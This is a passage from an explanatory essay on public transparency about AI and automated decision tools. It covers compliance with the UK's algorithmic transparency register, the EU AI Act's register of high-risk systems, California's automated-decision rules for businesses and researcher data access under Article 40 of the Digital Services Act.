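Compliance was very low at first. In March 2024 the register held seven records, and only eight of the 32 bodies that answered a National Audit Office survey said they always or usually complied, according to Computer Weekly. A year later MPs counted 33 records, as The Stack's *UK gov's AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit* reported. The register held more than 70 by May 2025, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, and 125 by spring 2026.

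By the end of 2025, according to the Government Digital Service, departments had published a record for every relevant tool they had identified by March 2025. This is progress, but the departments drew up the lists themselves, and the count leaves out the many public bodies attached to them. Police forces do not have to take part, and had submitted two records when somebody asked in 2024, according to the *Response* from DSIT, the technology department.

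Under the EU's AI Act, what gets published depends on the sector. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires a public register of high-risk systems, with a short description of each system's inputs and logic. Systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a separate section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. Even there, Article 49 doesn't require the description of inputs and logic. The risk of gaming cannot explain that omission, because smugglers and asylum seekers cannot read the section. The 2026 amendments postponed the main duties for these systems to December 2027, so there are no useful compliance figures yet.

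California's privacy agency has rules on automated decisions by businesses rather than public bodies. They cover important decisions, such as those about loans, housing and jobs, where software replaces or largely replaces human judgement. The rules are due to apply to existing systems from January 2027. A person can ask how the system reached a decision about them. The business may leave out trade secrets, as well as information that would compromise its ability to stop security breaches or resist fraud. That exception is narrowly worded, but the business is the first to apply it, and the person asking cannot see what was left out.

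The Digital Services Act gives outside researchers a stronger position. Under Article 40, a researcher who wants non-public data from a very large platform applies to a national regulator, which checks that the person belongs to a research organisation, has no commercial interest in the work and can keep the data safe. The project must concern risks that these platforms pose to society in the EU. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously weaken its security or expose confidential information. If it objects, it must propose another way to provide what the researcher needs. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025.

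Under this arrangement, a vetted researcher could ask to see the removed posts, which the EU's public database of moderation decisions lacks. The regulator decides whether to grant the request, so a platform cannot simply turn away a critic, as Lumen did with the journalist who wanted to study false takedown notices. But that journalist would probably not qualify under Article 40 either, because a newsroom is not a research organisation.
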